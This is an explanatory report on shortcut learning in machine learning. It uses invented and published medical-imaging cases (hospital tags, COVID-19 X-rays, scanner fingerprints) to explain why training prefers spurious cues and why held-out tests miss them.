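# Detecting and preventing shortcut learning in safety-critical machine learning, and why causal guarantees are hard to obtain

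## What a shortcut is, and the two causal questions it raises

In machine learning, a shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training data and on similar test data, but fails when an incidental cue it relies on no longer accompanies the correct answer. The term spread after *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) used it to describe a wide range of odd failures. One example is an image classifier that recognizes cows on pasture but fails on a cow at the beach, because it relies on the grass. A model that reads chest scans or steers a car can fail in the same way, and people may be hurt as a result.

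### Training, testing and a tag in the corner

Most of these models are trained by supervised learning. A developer collects examples, each with an input (a chest scan, say) and a label (whether the patient had pneumonia), and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its outputs match the labels. This is usually done by minimising the average error over the training examples, which is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The developer sets part of the data aside before training and scores the finished model on it. This held-out test set can reveal whether the model has only memorised its training examples, but the score indicates how well the model will perform in use only if the scans it receives there resemble the ones collected. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, warn that this assumption often fails when a model enters clinical use,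 and that a drop in performance is hard or impossible to measure there because new scans arrive without confirmed labels.

Take an invented case. A referral hospital treats the sicker patients of a region, and its scanners print a small tag in the corner of every image. A community hospital sees mostly healthy people and prints nothing. Each supplies 1,000 scans. Of the referral hospital's patients 900 have pneumonia, and of the community hospital's patients 100 do. A developer pools the scans and trains a model to detect pneumonia. One rule open to the model is to ignore the lungs and call every tagged scan pneumonia:

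| Group | Scans | Result of the tag rule |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, tag | 900 | right |
| Healthy, tag | 100 | wrong |
| Pneumonia, no tag | 100 | wrong |
| Healthy, no tag | 900 | right |

The rule is right 90% of the time, and it will score about the same on a held-out test set from the same two hospitals. At a third hospital, which prints no tags and where 300 patients in 1,000 have pneumonia, it calls everyone healthy. Accuracy falls to 70%, which may sound tolerable, but the rule has missed all 300 of the sick. A real network would probably mix its cues, going by the lungs where the shadow is plain and by the tag in doubtful cases, and the dependence would then be harder to see. (Networks also tend to take up simple cues first, and a tag is about as simple as a cue can be.)

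In the standard vocabulary, the lung tissue is the core feature, the property of the input that ought to decide the answer. The association between tag and pneumonia is a spurious correlation because it does not hold across the conditions in which the model will operate. Each hospital is an environment, a set of data gathered under one set of conditions. Within each of the first two hospitals, either every scan has the tag or none does, so the tag carries no information and the correlation exists only in the pooled data. The difference between the pooled data and the third hospital's scans is a distribution shift.

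Each row of the table is a group of examples that share both a label and a value of the cue. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes the usual comparison between a model's average error and its error on its worst group. The tag rule's accuracy is 90% on average and 0% on its worst group.

### From a horse to neural networks

A famous early example of a shortcut comes from Hans, a horse that the schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten exhibited in Germany in the first years of the twentieth century. Hans appeared to read, spell and do sums, tapping out his answers with a hoof. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes experiments to find out how the horse did it. Pfungst first varied whether the questioner knew the answer. When Hans had to tap the number on a card, he was right in 98% of 42 trials if the questioner knew the number and in 8% of 49 trials if nobody present did. Pfungst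 then used large blinders to vary whether Hans could see the questioner. Hans gave the right answer 89% of the time with the questioner in view and 6% of the time with the questioner out of view.

The cue was the questioner's posture. People unknowingly bent forward slightly after asking a question and jerked their heads up a little when the count reached the answer. Pfungst then gave the cue deliberately. He asked for the sum of three and four but held still until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped fourteen times. Twenty-six such trials gave similar results. Hans had already passed something like a held-out test with his earlier audiences, with new sums but the same sort of questioner.

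In a small artificial example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a network to tell stars from moons, using images in which stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with that layout but could only guess when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned location instead of shape. Three rules classify the training images equally well: judge by shape, judge by location, or count white pixels, since the moons are smaller. Nothing in those images shows that the experimenters intended shape. Geirhos and colleagues distinguish shortcuts from overfitting on the grounds that an overfitted rule already fails on new data of the same kind, whereas a shortcut fails only on data that differ systematically from the training data.

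Later definitions are more exact, at some cost. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training the spurious part carries information about the label that the core part lacks, and in deployment it carries none. With ⊥ for "is independent of", and a vertical bar for "once we know", the tag example reads:

- in training, tag ⊥ pneumonia | lungs is false;
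- in deployment, tag ⊥ pneumonia | lungs is true.

The tag meets this condition as long as the lungs alone leave the diagnosis uncertain, because in the pooled data a faint shadow was more likely to be pneumonia if the scan had the tag. Location in the stars and moons example does not meet it, because shape fully determines the label and location adds no information, but the network still used location. The looser definition at the start of this section covers both cases.

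Several research communities have studied the same failure under different names. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, include shortcuts, spurious correlations, Clever Hans behaviour and confounders among these names, and note that "confounder" can mislead. In causal analysis, a confounder is a common cause of two things, but many machine-learning papers use the word for the misleading cue itself, which in the example would be the tag. This report uses the causal sense. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Clever Hans Mirage*, add two neighbouring fields. Domain generalisation aims for good performance in environments absent from training, and group robustness aims for even performance across groups. The difference matters in practice because group robustness methods usually require information about which scans carry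 the tag, while domain generalisation methods may require only the hospital each scan came from.

Newer systems also learn shortcuts. *Spurious Tool Use* studies language-model agents trained by trial and reward to call either a web search tool or a code interpreter. In training, a formatting cue accompanied the factual questions, which require search. When the experimenters added the same cue to a mathematics problem that required code, the agent called the search tool instead.

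### How a tag comes to go with a disease

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows run from causes to their direct effects. According to *A causal framework for the drivers of animal social network structure*, an arrow from X to Y means that intervening on X changes the distribution of Y, while intervening on Y leaves X unchanged. Intervening on a variable means setting it from outside, regardless of what would normally determine it. Setting X to the value x is written do(X = x).

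In the pooled scans, 900 of the 1,000 tagged scans come from patients with pneumonia, so P(pneumonia | tag) = 0.9. This is an association in the records. If a technician printed the tag on all 2,000 scans, the same 1,000 of the 2,000 patients would still have pneumonia, so P(pneumonia | do(tag)), the probability of pneumonia after that change, is 0.5.

If the two numbers differ, the tag and the disease are linked by something other than the tag's effect on the disease. This can happen in three ways.

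The label may cause the cue. When pneumonia makes people ill enough, their doctors send them to the referral hospital, which tags its scans. The causal path is then pneumonia → hospital → tag. Bellamy, Hernán and Beam (2022) draw almost the same graph for COVID-19 and a hospital's watermark in *A structural characterization of shortcut features for prediction*.

A common cause may instead produce both the pneumonia and the tag. Suppose patients go to the nearest hospital whether or not they have pneumonia, and the district around the referral hospital has an older population. Living in that district then raises the chance of pneumonia and also determines which hospital scans the patient, so the causal structure is pneumonia ← district → hospital → tag.

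In the third case, the link arises when someone assembles the dataset. Tag and disease might be unrelated among all the region's patients, but the developer takes pneumonia cases mostly from the referral hospital's archive and healthy scans mostly from the community hospital's. Inclusion then depends on both a scan's tag and its label, and the two are correlated among the included scans. The graph is pneumonia → inclusion ← tag. Statisticians call this selection bias, and Castro and colleagues link it to Berkson's paradox, in which two unrelated traits appear related among the cases that pass a filter. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a dataset that keeps only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many reviews but only excellent horror films do, genre will predict the score in that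 dataset.

All three histories can produce exactly the four counts in the table, but the right remedy can depend on the history. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) describes pairs of medical cases that look identical in observational data, meaning data recorded without setting any of the variables. In one pair, a brain scan reveals the patient's age, which is a real risk factor for Alzheimer's disease, while a photograph of a skin lesion reveals the patient's race, which predicts the biopsy result only because access to dermatology clinics is unequal. Training a model to ignore the attribute may be sound for the skin lesions, but for Alzheimer's disease it discards information about age that a doctor would want to use.

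### What the model depends on, and what the disease depends on

Whether the model's output depends on the tag and whether pneumonia depends on the tag are separate causal questions, but they are easy to confuse. Veitch and colleagues distinguish them. Their formal condition concerns how the predicted label responds to an intervention, while people's intuitions about such tests concern how the true label responds.

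A developer can answer the first question by erasing the tag, leaving every other pixel unchanged, and comparing the model's outputs before and after. If the outputs match for every scan, Veitch and colleagues call the model counterfactually invariant to the tag. *Training calibration-based counterfactual explainers for deep learning models in medical image analysis* reports an experiment that deliberately planted a shortcut by writing the word PNEUMONIA in the top-left corner of every abnormal chest scan before training a model. Removing the word was then enough to change the model's output from abnormal to normal. A test like this is necessary because a correlation in the data does not prove that a model uses it. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, therefore searches the data for suspicious correlations and then checks whether the model relies on them.

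Editing is harder when a shortcut lacks the clean borders of a tag. Bellamy and colleagues mention that scanners from different manufacturers leave a signature in chest X-rays that the human eye cannot see and that can't simply be cropped out.

The second question is about cause and effect in patients, and editing scans cannot answer it. We already know that the tag does not cause pneumonia, but that knowledge comes from outside the 2,000 scans. The answer is harder to find for less familiar features. Suppose editing shows that the model responds to the size of the heart's shadow. An enlarged heart might make pneumonia more likely, an older illness might cause both, or the referral hospital might admit more heart patients. Editing the heart's shadow shows how the model reacts, but it cannot show which explanation is correct because it does not change the patient's heart.

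Castro and colleagues use an imagined edit to decide whether the image causes the label, which is a narrower question. They ask whether the label would have been different if someone had altered the image beforehand. A laboratory result would stay the same, but a radiologist's reading might change, and a radiologist who notices the tag may be more likely to write "pneumonia". In that case the tag causes the label in the dataset, though it still has no effect on the disease.

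For most diagnosis, a model should not be limited to causes of the disease. The shadow on the lung is an effect of pneumonia, yet it is the core feature. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) points to two senses of "spurious" in the literature, non-causal and non-robust. The lung shadow is spurious only in the first sense, but the second is the one that matters here. Bellamy and colleagues call a feature a shortcut if some path in the causal graph links it to the label in training but not in deployment. Pneumonia causes lung shadows at every hospital, but the path from pneumonia to the tag depends on one hospital's practices and may not exist elsewhere.

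Whether something is a shortcut therefore depends on where the model will be used. If it were used only at the two original hospitals, the tag would remain informative, at least until one of them changed its scanner settings. It also means that the editing test alone cannot show that a feature is a shortcut. A developer who sees the output change when the tag is removed can call the tag a shortcut only because she already knows what tags are.

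### Safety-critical uses

A use is safety-critical when a wrong output can injure someone. In such uses, the dangerous cases are usually rare, so they barely affect an average score. The untagged patients with pneumonia make up 5% of the pooled scans, so a model that missed all of them and got everything else right would score 95%. Regulators, hospitals or the public also usually want evidence before use begins, when data from the new conditions may not exist. Castro and colleagues list the US Food and Drug Administration and the World Health Organization among the bodies working on good practice for medical AI. They also say the evidence such bodies receive is weakened because developers often reuse one test set through many rounds of improvement. Information from the test set then leaks into training, and the reported score becomes a less accurate estimate of how the model would perform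 on new patients. A fresh test set from the same hospitals would fix that leak, but the tag rule would still score 90% on it.

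## Why ordinary training prefers shortcuts and ordinary tests miss them

Empirical risk minimisation scores a model by its average error, and the formula contains no term for how the model reaches its answers. Given n examples with inputs xᵢ and labels yᵢ, it selects the model f with the lowest value of

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

The loss ℓ measures how wrong one output is. For a classifier it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label, so a confident mistake costs a lot. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, write the expected loss as a sum over groups, Σ π_G R_G(f), where π_G is a group's share of the population and R_G(f) is the average loss within the group. A group with 1% of the scans gets 1% of the weight. (Some corrective methods, which a later section covers,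 change these weights.)

### When the shortcut is the best answer

Change the numbers in the tag example. Half the patients now have pneumonia, and the tag matches the label in 98% of scans. A visible sign in the lungs matches it in 95%. Given the label, the two cues err independently, and nothing else in the image helps. In 10,000 scans this gives:

| Tag | Lung sign | Scans | Best classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
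| right | right | 9,310 | right |
| right | wrong | 490 | right |
| wrong | right | 190 | wrong |
| wrong | wrong | 10 | wrong |

The last column follows from the odds. The tag is right 98% of the time, so it multiplies the odds of its answer by 0.98/0.02 = 49. The lung sign is right 95% of the time, so it multiplies the odds of its answer by 19. Because the errors are independent, the logarithms of these factors add. They are about 3.89 for the tag and 2.94 for the lung sign, so the best classifier always gives the tag's answer. The lung sign affects only the classifier's confidence, which is 99.9% when the cues agree and 72% when they don't.

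A classifier that uses only the tag is 98% accurate overall but 0% accurate on the 200 scans where the tag is misleading. A classifier that uses only the lung sign is 95% accurate on both, but ordinary training selects the first because its overall accuracy is higher. If the tag becomes random at a new hospital, the first classifier's accuracy falls to 50%, while the second's stays at 95%.

The training worked correctly. The developer asked for the lowest average error on these data, and following the tag achieves it. A million more scans from the same source would only confirm the 98 and 95 figures.

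D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this a structural failure. Their example is a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink doctors drew around suspicious lesions. The ink may reflect things the doctors knew that the photograph doesn't show, so the most accurate model on those photographs has to use it. In practice, the model would see the lesion before a doctor had judged it, so the ink would be missing.

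The conflict depends on how well the core features predict the label. If we add a second lung sign, also right 95% of the time and independent of the first, the two together (5.89) outweigh the tag. The best classifier then scores 99.6% overall and 90% on the scans where the tag misleads. D'Amour and colleagues note that in many perception tasks the relevant features are enough to determine the label with high certainty. Networks take shortcuts in those tasks too, so there must be a second mechanism.

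### Easy cues come first

Developers usually train networks by stochastic gradient descent, a long series of small adjustments that each reduce the loss on a small batch of examples. This procedure tends to find simple rules, which is known as simplicity bias. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested the strength of this bias on artificial data in which every feature could predict the label perfectly on its own. One feature separated the two classes with a single cut-off, while the others needed several because the classes alternated in bands. To see which features a trained network used, they shuffled a feature's values across examples. The network did no better than guessing when they shuffled the simple feature, but shuffling all the complex ones had no effect, even when there were 249 of them.

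They then stacked pairs of pictures, with a handwritten zero above every car and a handwritten one above every truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone. In another experiment, the simple feature was right only 95% of the time and the complex ones 100%, but the networks still relied on the simple one and scored about 95% on the test. Unlike in the 98/95 case, the shortcut here was not the best solution to the training problem. Combining several networks into an ensemble didn't fix this.

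Shah and colleagues only conjectured that the result holds more widely. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) explains that these early demonstrations used partly artificial images because the field had no general definition of a feature.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved a version of the effect for a small network. Their label depends on whether two bits of the input differ, so neither bit is informative alone. A third bit agrees with the label in most examples, and the network's weight on it grows exponentially fast from the start. The network soon classifies those examples by a wide margin. They then generate little further error, so learning slows before the two-bit rule has developed. As the input gets longer, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where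 the third bit agrees with the label and 0% on examples where it doesn't. This happens even when there is enough data for the network to learn the two-bit rule if the third bit were absent. The proof requires the share of conflicting examples to shrink towards zero. When that share stays fixed, they have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the two-bit rule but also keeps the shortcut.

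So the amount of data matters, and Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to calculate how much. They treat learning as compression. A rule p costs L(p) bits to describe, plus D(p) extra bits for each of N labels because its predictions are imperfect, and the learner picks the rule with the lowest total

L(p) + N · D(p).

Suppose a tag rule takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.15 bits per scan, while a lung rule takes 2,100 bits and wastes 0.05. The lung rule uses fewer bits in total once there are more than 2,000/0.1 = 20,000 scans. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits with added colours and watermarks. The dataset sizes at which networks switched cues correlated at 0.976 with the predicted sizes.

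However, more data did not always help. Past a certain training set size, the networks switched from the digit's shape to the watermarks, which were harder to learn but predicted the label better. Similarly, a larger archive from the same hospitals might end a network's reliance on a crude tag, but a still larger one might lead it to rely on a subtle scanner signature. In the 98/95 example, the tag is both simpler and more predictive than the lung sign, so adding data never favors a rule based on the lung sign alone.

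Simplicity bias also generally helps performance on new data, according to *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025), which notes that researchers had mostly measured the bias in small models.

### Pretraining and size

Most developers now start from a network already trained on a large general dataset, and Marty and colleagues suggest that this pretraining makes complex rules easier to learn. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports a test in which the animal's colour usually indicated whether a picture showed a dog or a cat. A network trained from scratch relied mainly on colour, but the same network relied more on the animal when it was pretrained on the photograph collection ImageNet. This was a favourable case, since ImageNet contains dogs and cats. Pretraining would presumably help less with recognising a faint shadow on a lung.

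Increasing model size on its own is a weaker remedy. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public models that match images to text, ranging from 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. In one test, the models had to identify the type of a car when both the background and a nearby object could suggest the wrong answer. Across the models, size had a rank correlation of 0.68 with accuracy on ImageNet but only 0.05 with worst-group accuracy on the cars. When only size varied, larger models scored on average 2.6 points higher on ImageNet and 4.2 points lower on the worst group of cars. The car results varied widely, with worst-group accuracy rising in 12 of the 26 comparisons and falling in 13.

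The training data made more difference. Models trained on one curated set of about two billion images averaged 78.7% on the worst group, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered set of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues credit curation for the gap, though the models may also differ in other ways.

Other work finds the same weakness in models that generate text. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that, before correction, a model described an object as present in 56–65% of test images that showed only the object's usual surroundings. For language models, *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) warns that a low training loss may mean only that the model has learned the easiest pattern, such as a familiar phrase.

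### Memorising the exceptions

Once a shortcut works for most training examples, most of the remaining training loss comes from the exceptions. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) presents this as an opportunity because, as the majority contributes less to each update, the exceptions can dominate and move a capable model towards the core feature. But a large network can also memorise an exception by using a detail found only in that image.

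Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, compared the two outcomes in a small simulation. The core feature always matched the label, and a stronger, easier cue matched the label 90% of the time. When the inputs contained nothing else, the model first learned the easy cue, then failed on the exceptions, and finally moved to the core feature. When every input also had its own random noise, the model used the noise to memorise the exceptions. Training loss reached zero, so there was no error left to push the model towards the core feature, and it failed on new exceptions. Bayat and colleagues also prove that linear models reach perfect training accuracy with or without the noise, but that with enough noise their answers on new inputs follow the cue.

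A network that can memorise could also use the core feature and memorise the examples where that feature points to the wrong label. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, argue that training favours the solution that requires less memorisation. In the 98/95 example, a model that follows the tag has 200 scans left to memorise, compared with 500 for a model that follows the lung sign.

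Their experiments included a hair-colour classifier for photographs of celebrities, where blond men were rare. The networks were trained with extra weight on the rare groups. The smallest network got 12.4% of its worst group wrong in training and 25.6% in testing. The largest networks made no training errors but got more than 60% of the worst group wrong in testing, even though their average test error was lower. Without the extra weight (plain ERM), networks of every size did badly on the worst group.

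Memorisation does not explain every such failure. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) studied a network trained to tell land birds from water birds, mostly in images where the background matched the bird's habitat. The network correctly classified 47.8% of land birds on water in training and 35.7% in testing, compared with about 97% of land birds on land in both. Disabling at most three of the network's channels changed training accuracy by up to 12 percentage points in the rare groups and by about 2 in the common ones. Test accuracy in the rare groups stayed fairly stable, which is consistent with those channels storing individual training examples. Still, the network misclassified more than half of the land birds on water even in training, so memorisation accounts for only part of its errors on them.

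A held-out test exposes memorised exceptions only if someone scores the rare groups separately. Bayat and colleagues list an ERM model for the hair-colour task with 95.6% accuracy on average but 47.2% on its worst group.

### Models that tie on the test

Several different models may score equally well even on a careful held-out test. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many such models. They illustrate this with a standard epidemic model. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts are enough to estimate this rate, but not β and D separately. A β of 0.5 with a D of 5 fits the counts as well as a β of 0.4 with a D of 10, since both give a rate of 0.3. D'Amour and colleagues found pairs of values that matched the early data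 equally well but predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart.

They then trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, an arbitrary number that sets details such as the starting weights. On the standard test, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the standard test was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated images.

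In one experiment, ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs varied more in performance on a camera type absent from training than on the ordinary test set. Two copies whose predicted probabilities matched actual disease rates about equally well on the familiar cameras differed in this respect on the new one. Only 287 images came from the new camera, but a statistical test suggested that the small sample did not easily explain the extra variation (p = 0.007).

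If a shortcut is the best answer to the training problem, every well-trained copy should take it, so variation between copies points to underspecification. When models tie on the original test, a developer can look for one that uses the lungs without losing any accuracy on that test, but in the 98/95 example, giving up the tag lowers accuracy by three points. Underspecification also makes rival products harder to compare. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) shows in medical imaging simulations that variation between seeds raises the amount of evidence needed to call one model better than another.

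### When a cue is worth keeping

The three-point difference means that, of the 5,000 people with pneumonia in the 10,000 scans, the classifier that follows the tag misses 100 and the one that uses only the lung sign misses 250. The shortcut finds more of the sick as long as the hospitals keep tagging scans as they do now. A cue that radiologists don't use may still be valid. Geirhos and colleagues note that in medicine the aim may be to do better than people, and *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* acknowledges that an object's surroundings can sometimes help a model recognise it.

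Whether to keep the tag depends on how likely it is to fail. Let p be the chance that it becomes random in use. The classifier that follows the tag has an expected accuracy of (98 − 48p)%, which beats 95% only if p is below 1/16, or about 6%. A hospital might reasonably insist on a much smaller p, because if the tag fails, the number of missed patients rises from 100 to 2,500. The scans do not show what p is, and a later section gives the proof that passively collected data can leave the causal questions behind p unanswered. To estimate p, the developer would have to ask the hospitals who prints the tags and whether they plan to change the scanners.

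## Shortcuts in medical image models

The invented case of the tagged scans closely resembles a real one. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from two American hospitals. Pneumonia was far more common at one hospital than at the other, and the X-rays contained clues to where they came from, such as the metal token that technicians place at the edge of the image to mark the patient's left or right side.

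### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

The study used 158,323 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays, 1.2% of those from NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays were of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The software that labelled them also counted pneumonia whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, a looser standard than the one used for the other two sources.

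Zech and colleagues trained one network on data from each of the first two hospitals and another on data from both. They kept all the Indiana X-rays for an external test, which uses patients from a hospital that supplied no training data. An internal test uses held-out patients from the training hospitals. The results below are AUCs (areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve). An AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

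| Training data | Test: NIH | Test: Mount Sinai | Test: both pooled | Test: Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on its pooled internal test and 0.815 in Indiana. Within either training hospital, though, it did about as well as the network trained there alone. The 0.931 comes mostly from comparing patients from different hospitals. Nearly three-quarters of the possible pairs in the pooled test match a Mount Sinai patient who has pneumonia with an NIH patient who doesn't, and a model can rank such a pair correctly just by recognising the hospital. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

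A separate network trained to recognise the hospital correctly identified it for 99.95% of the NIH test images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. The metal tokens helped, but cropping them out would not have hidden the hospital. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 of the regions, on average, were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

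The lower score in Indiana might have had other causes, such as different patients or different labelling. Zech and colleagues therefore built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. Each set had 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai, and 5% of the total had pneumonia. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 internally and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it was 0.899 internally and 0.641 in Indiana. With the imbalance reversed, it was 0.849 internally and 0.683 in Indiana.

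The internal gains are strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a cue. The evidence that this made them worse in Indiana is weaker, because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia and the confidence intervals for the Indiana scores of 0.732 and 0.641 overlap. Even so, an inflated internal score can mislead a buyer. With the threshold set to catch 95% of pneumonia cases, the network trained on both hospitals correctly cleared 70.6% of patients without pneumonia in the internal test but only 23.0% in Indiana.

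### Wards, scanners and chest tubes

A model trained for use in one hospital can still learn shortcuts. At Mount Sinai, a network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 portable X-rays in the test set came from the wards or the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so knowing the department could help predict it. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with black and white inverted. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they went through the images by hand.

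Hospital staff use a portable scanner when a patient is too ill to move. A model that recognises portable X-rays therefore picks up part of the staff's existing judgement of how sick the patient is.

Treatment can also leave a cue in the image. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often drain it through a chest tube. Many of the NIH X-rays labelled as pneumothorax show the tube, so a network could learn to detect the tube instead of the condition. The tube results from treating the pneumothorax, and other hospitals use chest tubes too, so this shortcut could pass an external test on another hospital's archive. It would fail in an emergency department, where patients most need the diagnosis and do not yet have a tube. Zech and colleagues raise this as a risk but did not measure it in their own networks.

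### COVID-19 X-rays from two sources

In 2020, many research groups reported that their networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. They often took the COVID-19 images from one collection and the negative images from another. This is nearly the worst form of the selection problem described in the first section, because any consistent difference between the collections matched the label perfectly.

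DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a dataset to see what a network would learn from it. They combined 408 COVID-19 X-rays, collected from published figures and websites, with 112,120 negative ones from NIH. For comparison, they assembled a second dataset whose positive and negative images came from the same region of Spain. The network trained on the first dataset had an AUC of 0.992 on its internal test and 0.76 on the Spanish images, losing about half of its advantage over guessing. A network trained on the Spanish images fell from 0.995 to 0.70 when tested on the first dataset, although DeGrave and colleagues had expected the Spanish data to contain fewer shortcuts.

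They considered other explanations for the drop. Simpler models did no better on the external data. The two datasets also defined a positive case differently, and many Spanish patients with a positive laboratory test may have had no visible signs in their lungs. Counting only patients in whom a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 did not close the gap.

Editing the images gave more direct evidence. In one example, DeGrave and colleagues took the left-right marker from a COVID-19 X-ray and put it on a negative one. The network's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Only about four of 1,000 random patches of the same size raised it more. Putting the negative image's marker on the COVID-19 image lowered that image's estimate only to about 99%, so the marker was one of several cues, which also included the position of the patient's shoulders.

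A good external score would not have ruled out shortcuts either. If men in a dataset have COVID-19 more often than women, a network that can tell a patient's sex from an X-ray will do better than it should at any hospital where the same is true. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise both sex and the direction of the beam through the chest at new hospitals. They conclude that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance. They measured the loss of about half of that performance at new hospitals, but not how much of the remainder came from shortcuts that also worked there.

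*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* identifies shortcut learning as a major reason why a review found a lack of clinically usable imaging models one year into the pandemic. Better data collection can help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts in COVID-19 chest x-ray data sets* reports telltale differences in sharpness and contrast in an early public dataset compiled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

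### Two machines of the same model

Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, tested whether hospitals using photoacoustic imaging could avoid the problem by all buying the same model of scanner. This newer technique sends laser pulses into tissue and records the resulting ultrasound, and it can map blood oxygen. The researchers examined four units of one commercial scanner and had patient data from two of them, covering 295 people, about half of whom had peripheral artery disease.

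Each unit left its own traces in the images, such as streaks from broken sensors or rings of stray noise. Bender and colleagues removed as many of these traces as they could, but a network still distinguished the two units with an AUC of 1.0. It reached 0.98 from patches of tissue 3 millimetres square if it was given images from all six laser wavelengths.

They then trained networks to detect the disease, choosing the training images so that illness and machine were correlated to different degrees. At a correlation of 0.5, with equal group sizes, one machine had scanned three quarters of the sick people and the other three quarters of the healthy people. The network trained on these images tended to classify people scanned by the first machine as sick and those scanned by the second as healthy. It performed well on test data with the same imbalance, but its score fell sharply as the imbalance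 weakened or reversed. Some bias was already visible at a correlation of 0.25, which corresponds to a five-to-three split. A study could easily have such a split if one clinic sees more sick people, or by chance if the study is small.

Disease was harder to detect than the machine, which probably made this worse. The disease networks reached an AUC of only about 0.77, while the machine could be recognised perfectly, so the shortcut was easy to learn and reliable. When Bender and colleagues balanced the data, the network's accuracy did not differ significantly between the machines, even though its early layers still carried information about which machine had made the image. The two units were different versions of the product, so some of the differences may come from the version and not from the individual machine.

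### Answering without the image

Many newer systems take an image and a written question and reply in words. Developers compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. The written question is another source of shortcuts, because its wording may hint at the answer.

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, measured how far such hints could take a model. They chose six benchmarks, three medical and three general, and put the questions to GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which were among the leading models of late 2025. They asked each question with its images and again without them, leaving the text unchanged. Their mirage score is

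accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images × 100%.

The models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average without the images. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks towards the top of that range.

The score makes no allowance for lucky guesses. One of the medical benchmarks consists of yes/no questions, and a model that gets 80% of such questions right with the images would have a mirage score of 62.5% if it tossed a coin without them. The averages also hide differences between models. On a microscopy benchmark of 1,042 questions, GPT-5.1 got 43.8% right without images and 61.5% with them, for a mirage score of 71%. Gemini 3 Pro got 32.1% and 68.8%, for a score of 47%. (The second result conflicts with a claim elsewhere in *Mirage* that every model got more of its accuracy from the text than the images added.)

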